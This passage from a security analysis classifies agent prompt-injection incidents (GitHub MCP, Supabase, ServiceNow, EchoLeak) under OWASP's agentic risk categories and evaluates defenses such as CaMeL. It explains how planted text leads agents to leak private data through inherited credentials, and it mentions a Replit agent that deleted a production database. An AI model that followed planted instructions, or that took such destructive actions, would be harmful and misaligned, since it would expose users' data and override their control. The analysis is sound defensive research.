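In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because attacks on the strongest models rarely worked even without CaMeL. The researchers turned off all policies on data, so these results measure only the protection a fixed plan provides, not whether labels would stop a leak in a task like Maya's.

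The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on the original AgentDojo at 67%. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drop on 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. The smaller drop for stronger models is encouraging, although 13 points is still a lot to lose in an agent people use every day.

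Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and adjust. Developers have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, and a plan can handle an unexpected result only if it already contains a branch for it. Outside text can still influence which branch runs, though it can't add a new one.

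Tallam and Miller list further drawbacks. Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and a company with hundreds of tools needs a policy for each. Information can also leak without appearing in any message. If a plan visits a public website as many times as the value of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

### Later designs and practical use

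Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT, from September 2026, checks a plan before it runs. It converts the planned program into a model of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool searches for one that breaks a rule, such as sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If the tool finds such a path, the planner gets a description of it and can try again. This avoids wasting tool calls on a plan that would fail near the end. Because the method simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL's interpreter still handles checks that depend on actual values or readers.

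Progent, a 2025 system that controls an agent's privileges, has a mode that developers can add without modifying the agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for multi-CaMeL, which came from different models and a modified benchmark.

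In September 2025, Supabase recommended CaMeL to developers who run the whole system, including the model. It did not report that it or its customers were using CaMeL. The advice doesn't apply to people like Invariant's repository owner, because someone who uses Claude Desktop or Cursor can't replace the way the application plans its tool calls. GitHub's optional labels for private and untrusted data apply part of the same idea in a released product, but without CaMeL's enforcement.

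## Which OWASP category does each case support?

The GitHub and Supabase cases are mainly evidence of identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), because a narrower credential would have stopped both leaks and still let the agent do its job. The ServiceNow case is better evidence of tool misuse (ASI02). The test used here is not OWASP's, and by OWASP's own definitions all three cases fit both categories as well as goal hijack (ASI01).

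### OWASP's own record

OWASP keeps a public table of agent failures and attacks on agents, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*. In October 2025, the table included Invariant's attack as "GitPublic Issue Repo Hijack". The entry used codes from OWASP's earlier guide to agentic threats, T06 (goal manipulation) and T12 (agent communication poisoning). The entry did not include T02 (tool misuse) or T03 (privilege compromise), the predecessors of ASI02 and ASI03.

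Other rows describe similar attacks, in which an agent reads a stranger's text and then exposes private data. Their codes differ, partly because contributors were starting to use the newer list.

| Attack | Data exposed | Codes in OWASP's table |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft Copilot) | emails, files and chat logs | goal manipulation |
| GitHub issue | private repositories | goal manipulation, agent communication poisoning |
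| ChatGPT Operator | pages that require a login | goal manipulation, tool misuse, privilege compromise |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce) | customer records | ASI01, ASI02 |
| Gemini Trifecta (Google) | data in connected Google services | ASI01, ASI02 |

Only the row for Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, includes privilege compromise. Text on a web page led Operator to open pages where the user was logged in. Invariant's agent did much the same with a token instead of a login session, and nothing in the two descriptions explains why only Operator's row includes the category. Contributors probably added the rows at different times without a common coding rule.

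A copy of the table stored in June 2026 appears to give the GitHub case five of the newer codes: ASI01, ASI02, ASI06 (memory and context poisoning), ASI07 (insecure inter-agent communication) and ASI08 (cascading failures). ASI03 is still missing. Some of these codes are hard to defend. In their incident registry, Kumar and colleagues set out the minimum evidence for each code. ASI07 requires someone to inject, alter, intercept or replay a message between agents, but Invariant's demonstration had only one agent. ASI08 requires a fault to spread to other agents, sessions or workflows, but Invariant's whole attack took place in one session. ASI06 is more plausible, since the planted issue was stored text that affected what the agent did later.

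When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced the OWASP list, they also gave "GitHub MCP exploit" as an example of a sixth category, supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), but did not specify which exploit they meant. Sotiropoulos describes a similar one in the slides, in which an attacker causes a GitHub tool to return output suggesting further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. If they meant Invariant's attack, ASI04 is a poor fit, because the draft by M and Goodman reserves that category for a tool that is itself "poisoned, impersonated or malicious", and Invariant had not tampered with GitHub's tool.

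The October 2025 table has no row for Supabase, and AppOmni did not publish the ServiceNow test until the following month.

### Permitted calls and inherited rights

The three cases arguably show tool misuse, which OWASP lists as ASI02. GitHub, PostgreSQL and ServiceNow allowed every call because the agent's credential covered it, and the tools worked as their developers intended. The harm came when the agent read private data and then wrote it where the attacker could see it. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, puts a very similar attack under ASI02. In its example, a support agent reads a ticket, looks up a customer's record and emails the record to an address that the attacker put in the ticket. Aviatrix calls this the confused-deputy problem and says ASI02 includes tools that chain into "an outcome no single tool was authorized to produce".

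One could just as easily argue that the cases show privilege abuse (ASI03). The agents could reach the private READMEs, the tokens and ticket INC0000001 only because the repository owner, the developer and the administrator had access. The agents then used that access on behalf of someone who lacked it. The security firm Zealynx describes a recurring form of ASI03 in which MCP servers run with the developer's full access and stored credentials.

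The same firms disagree about other incidents. In June 2025 the software company Asana disclosed that its MCP server could show users other organizations' tasks and files. Zealynx lists this incident under ASI03. Aviatrix discusses it under ASI02, although it acknowledges that faulty authorization code caused the problem and that nobody manipulated an agent. Zealynx also assigns a flaw in a developer tool called MCP Inspector to ASI03, while OWASP's table lists it under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI05.

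OWASP's boundary rule, based on whether privileges are authorized or inherited, doesn't settle which category each case supports. ServiceNow is the clearest example. By default, its agents take on the permissions of whoever starts them, so the privileges they inherit are the same ones the platform authorizes them to use. The rule could separate the categories only if an agent's authorized and inherited privileges differed.

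Under Kumar and colleagues' coding rules, all three cases would receive both codes, because ASI03 applies whenever someone abuses credentials or inherited privileges, even if the agent stayed within its granted privileges.

The drafters' stricter rule, which distinguishes persuading an agent from impersonating someone, puts the GitHub, Supabase and ServiceNow ticket attacks in ASI02, because the planted text only persuaded the agent. It would put BodySnatcher in ASI03, because Costello first posed as an administrator and then had the agent create an account. This sensibly separates Costello's two findings, but it can't distinguish an agent with a needlessly powerful token from one whose token grants only the access it needs.

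*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* sets three conditions for ASI03 in its audit procedure: an unverified claim that escalates privileges or bypasses confirmation; an origin for that claim in forged context, poisoned memory or invalid delegation; and high-privilege actions outside the agent's expected permissions. In the GitHub case, the closest thing to such a claim is the statement that the author didn't care about privacy, which is a false claim about consent, not authority. Even if an auditor accepted that statement as meeting the first condition and treated the planted issue as forged context, the third condition would still depend on whether the token or the task defined the agent's expected permissions.

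Both agents in Costello's ServiceNow test had the administrator's permissions and differed only in their tools. The attack therefore does not match one of OWASP's examples for ASI03, in which, according to PointGuard AI's summary, a low-privilege agent relays valid-looking instructions to a high-privilege one. Although the two look similar, that example is not a reason to classify the attack as ASI03.

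### A test by remedy

Asking which repair would have stopped the attack helps to classify each case. The test proposed here, which is not part of OWASP's guidance, replaces the agent's credential with the narrowest one the system could issue for the user's task. The agent can still combine its tools in any way the new credential allows.

- If the attack now fails, the case supports ASI03, because the agent had authority that its task didn't need.
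- If the attack still works, and only a limit on how the agent combines its tools would stop it, the case supports ASI02.

In the earlier notation, let *E* be the set of actions that the attack performs with the agent's credential. Narrowing the credential stops the attack if

E ⊄ N(t),

which means that at least one step of the attack is something the task doesn't need. If E ⊆ N(t), the task needs every step, and the credential must allow them all.

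People who work with the list offer some support for this approach. Zealynx says ASI02 and ASI03 overlap on over-privileged tools but "the fix layers are different". In slides, Sotiropoulos describes ASI03 as an agent that "inherits more authority than it should have", which implies that inheriting authority isn't a fault in itself. The test uses the task to determine how much authority an agent should have.

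| Case and task | Narrowest credential for the task | Does it stop the leak? | Limit on combining tools that would stop it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: look at the issues on *pacman* | token that can only read *pacman* | yes | one repository per session | ASI03 |
| Supabase: show the latest ticket | *support* role, or a read-only user | yes | no write to a ticket after reading *integration_tokens* | ASI03 |
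| ServiceNow: categorise a ticket | a role for service-desk work | probably not | separate teams for the two agents | ASI02 |

The GitHub entry is the easiest to defend. The owner asked about one public repository, and GitHub could already issue a token for that repository alone. But the category depends on the task. If the owner had asked for Maya's bug fix, which uses private test code and ends with a public comment, even the narrowest token for that task would have allowed that code to leak, and the case would have supported ASI02.

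For Supabase, the *support* role would have stopped the read, and a read-only user would have stopped the write. The server's settings did not let developers limit an agent to particular tables, so a developer who wanted the *support* role might have had to connect the assistant to the database in some other way. But read-only mode was already available and was enough for displaying a ticket. If an assistant also had to post replies, an attack that used it to copy another customer's messages into the thread would instead be evidence for ASI02, because the *support* role allows both steps, which support staff need.

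The ServiceNow entry is less certain. Someone who sorts tickets normally has to read many of them and save a category on each, so a role for that job would probably allow the agent to read INC0000001 and edit INC0000002. The case could move to ASI03 if the agent only had to suggest a category, because a role that could read tickets but not edit them would have been enough. It could also move there if INC0000001 was closed to ordinary service-desk staff, because their role could not have read it. However, Costello's low-privileged user couldn't open anyone else's tickets, which suggests an ordinary restriction rather than special protection for INC0000001.

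A credential limited to the rights that the administrator and the ticket's author share would also have stopped the ServiceNow leak. The table omits it because ServiceNow's role masking uses lists that an administrator sets in advance, which don't change with each ticket's author. If ServiceNow offered such a credential and the agent could still categorise tickets with it, the test would put the case under ASI03. A case can move from ASI02 to ASI03 as services start to issue finer-grained credentials.

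Costello's further tests, in which an agent gave the attacker's account the admin role, belong in ASI03 because categorising a ticket never requires assigning roles and a service-desk role wouldn't allow it. Different attacks in the same research post therefore support different categories.

### Where the test departs from OWASP

The test assigns ties to ASI03. The GitHub attack is a tie because either a one-repository rule or a narrower token would have stopped it, and the Supabase attack also had remedies of both kinds. ASI03 is preferred because users would have lost nothing if the surplus rights were removed, while a one-repository rule also blocks legitimate work. This is a choice, and someone who assigned ties to ASI02 would put all three cases there.

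The drafting of ASI02 gives mixed support for this boundary. The first example in M and Goodman's draft was an email summariser that could also delete or send messages. A reviewer asked whether this was just a classic permissions problem. The reply was an emphatic yes, but the example stayed because choosing the wrong permissions is one of the biggest problems with tools. Under the test, an attack that made the summariser delete messages would be ASI03, since a read-only credential would stop it. OWASP kept over-privileged tools in ASI02, so the test changes part of OWASP's boundary instead of interpreting it.

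The draft also contained an example of tool chaining, in which an agent reads a database, exports the results to a file and emails them to an outside address. A reviewer assigned this example to ASI03 too, and an author agreed to remove it. Yet the published ASI02 entry includes agents that query an internal system and forward the results outside. Including them is consistent with the test, provided that the agent's job requires each step.

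Some controls don't belong clearly to either kind of remedy. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* recommends operating-system-level sandboxing for both ASI02 and ASI03. A sandbox can restrict which files an agent opens, much like a narrower credential, and it can also restrict where the agent sends data. When a sandbox stops an attack, the test is inconclusive until someone works out which restriction stopped it.

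### Does goal hijack already cover the cases?

In all three demonstrations, someone else's text changed what the agent was trying to do. None of the leaks would have happened without this goal hijack (ASI01). One could therefore object that ASI01 is sufficient to classify the cases, and that ASI02 and ASI03 only describe the consequences.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), a study of how to trace an attack on an agent back to its source, supports this view. Its threat model has only two agent-specific attacks, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning. It states that these can account for every OWASP category that concerns what agents do, and it treats privilege escalation as a risk inherited from traditional software. The study's method is to find the "compromise entry point", the line of code that called an outside service and received the malicious data.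 In Invariant's demonstration, this would be the call that fetched the issues on *pacman*.

ASI01 is the right category for explaining how the instructions got in. If the owner's token had covered only *pacman*, the agent would have fetched the same issue and might still have followed it, but no private data would have leaked. ASI01 fits both this harmless version of the attack and the harmful one, so it can't explain the difference between them.

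EchoLeak, OWASP's leading example of ASI01 (goal hijack), shows why access matters too. In that attack, an email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak confidential data. Sotiropoulos notes in his slides that Copilot did so using the victim's permissions, and recommends both content filters and least privilege designed for agents. A developer who classified the problem only as goal hijack might concentrate on detecting hostile text, which nobody can yet do reliably, and leave the token's permissions unchanged.

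The objection is right that the three cases support ASI01 more strongly than ASI02 or ASI03, because classifying them under ASI01 doesn't require deciding whose privileges count or how to break a tie. Kumar and colleagues list the dominant code first on each record, followed by any others. Under that system, ASI01 would come first for all three cases, followed by ASI03 for GitHub and Supabase and ASI02 for ServiceNow.

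### One case under several codes

Giving a case several codes can make the evidence look larger than it is. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes to 451 records, an average of 2.14 per record, and 350 of the records have more than one. Counting each code as a separate piece of evidence would more than double the total without adding any events. The three demonstrations, each filed under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03, would become nine entries.

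Whether this is a problem depends on what the codes are for. If they are meant to show what can happen, the GitHub case is full evidence that an attacker can exploit inherited rights through an agent, even if it also shows goal hijack. If they are meant to measure how often such things happen, the case counts as one event, however many categories it supports. A case that adds one to every category also doesn't help in comparing the categories.

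Giving a case several codes is justified only if the evidence supports each one separately. If OWASP's table does list the GitHub case under inter-agent communication, it adds an example to a category whose mechanism the attack didn't involve. The complaint about inflation is correct for such codes. The test by remedy reduces the problem for ASI02 and ASI03, because it assigns each attack only one of the two for a given task.

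Counting only the dominant code would avoid double counting, but the totals would still be unreliable. Automatic rules assigned all the codes for 175 of the 451 records. A second person reviewed the records and labels but could see the first person's decisions, so the registry has no measure of how often two independent coders would agree. Aviatrix and Zealynx classify the same incident differently, which suggests that coders might often disagree on whether to use ASI02 or ASI03.

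### What a staged demonstration can show

One successful run proves that an attack is possible. The researchers also explained how the attacks work by describing the planted text, the agent's access and how the data got out. Supabase and ServiceNow confirmed important parts of these accounts. The test by remedy requires this kind of evidence because it depends on which steps an attack needed, not on how often anyone has tried it.

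Frequency is another matter. Roughly, the share of agents that leak data in this way over some period is

s × h × f × m,

where *s* is the share of agents with a dangerous combination of access, *h* is the chance that such an agent meets hostile text, *f* is the chance that it follows the text, and *m* is the chance that nobody and nothing stops it in time. Each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The researchers set *s* and *h* to one by building a vulnerable system and planting the text themselves. They also played the user who let the calls through. Their success shows that *f* is above zero for the model they used, but not by how much, since they didn't publish success rates. Even if *f* were one half, leaks would affect at most one agent in 20,000 if only one in 10,000 ever met such text.

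Collecting more demonstrations doesn't solve this. Of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, 285 are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, and five of those involve harm to a real party. The other 202 are attacks or attempts in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 involve real harm. The proportion of harmful incidents in the registry therefore depends largely on how many demonstrations it includes.

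One prolific publisher can noticeably change the share of records that involve harm. Of 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Removing the 75 records whose first source was the security research site embracethered.com, none of which involved realised harm, raises the share to 31% (81 of 261), although the agents are no more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report controls that worked. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could influence what they collected and how they coded it.

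The three cases can't show whether ASI02 is a bigger problem than ASI03. Aviatrix calls tool misuse (ASI02) OWASP's number two agentic risk, after goal hijack. Two of the cases support ASI03 and one supports ASI02, but this doesn't contradict that ranking, because the cases are well-known demonstrations and not a representative sample of agent incidents. Each also came from a company that sells protection for agents and had reason to choose a striking target.

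OWASP's announcement did not clearly distinguish possible harm from actual harm. After a list of examples that included EchoLeak and the GitHub exploit, Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that these risks were not theoretical but "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". That description fits the Replit incident, also on their list, in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a live production database, but it does not fit EchoLeak as far as anyone has documented. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realised because they found no record of harm to a customer, even though the paper they cite for it has "real-world" in its title. Invariant's GitHub exploit would also count as demonstrated under their rules, since the private repositories it exposed belonged to a demo account.
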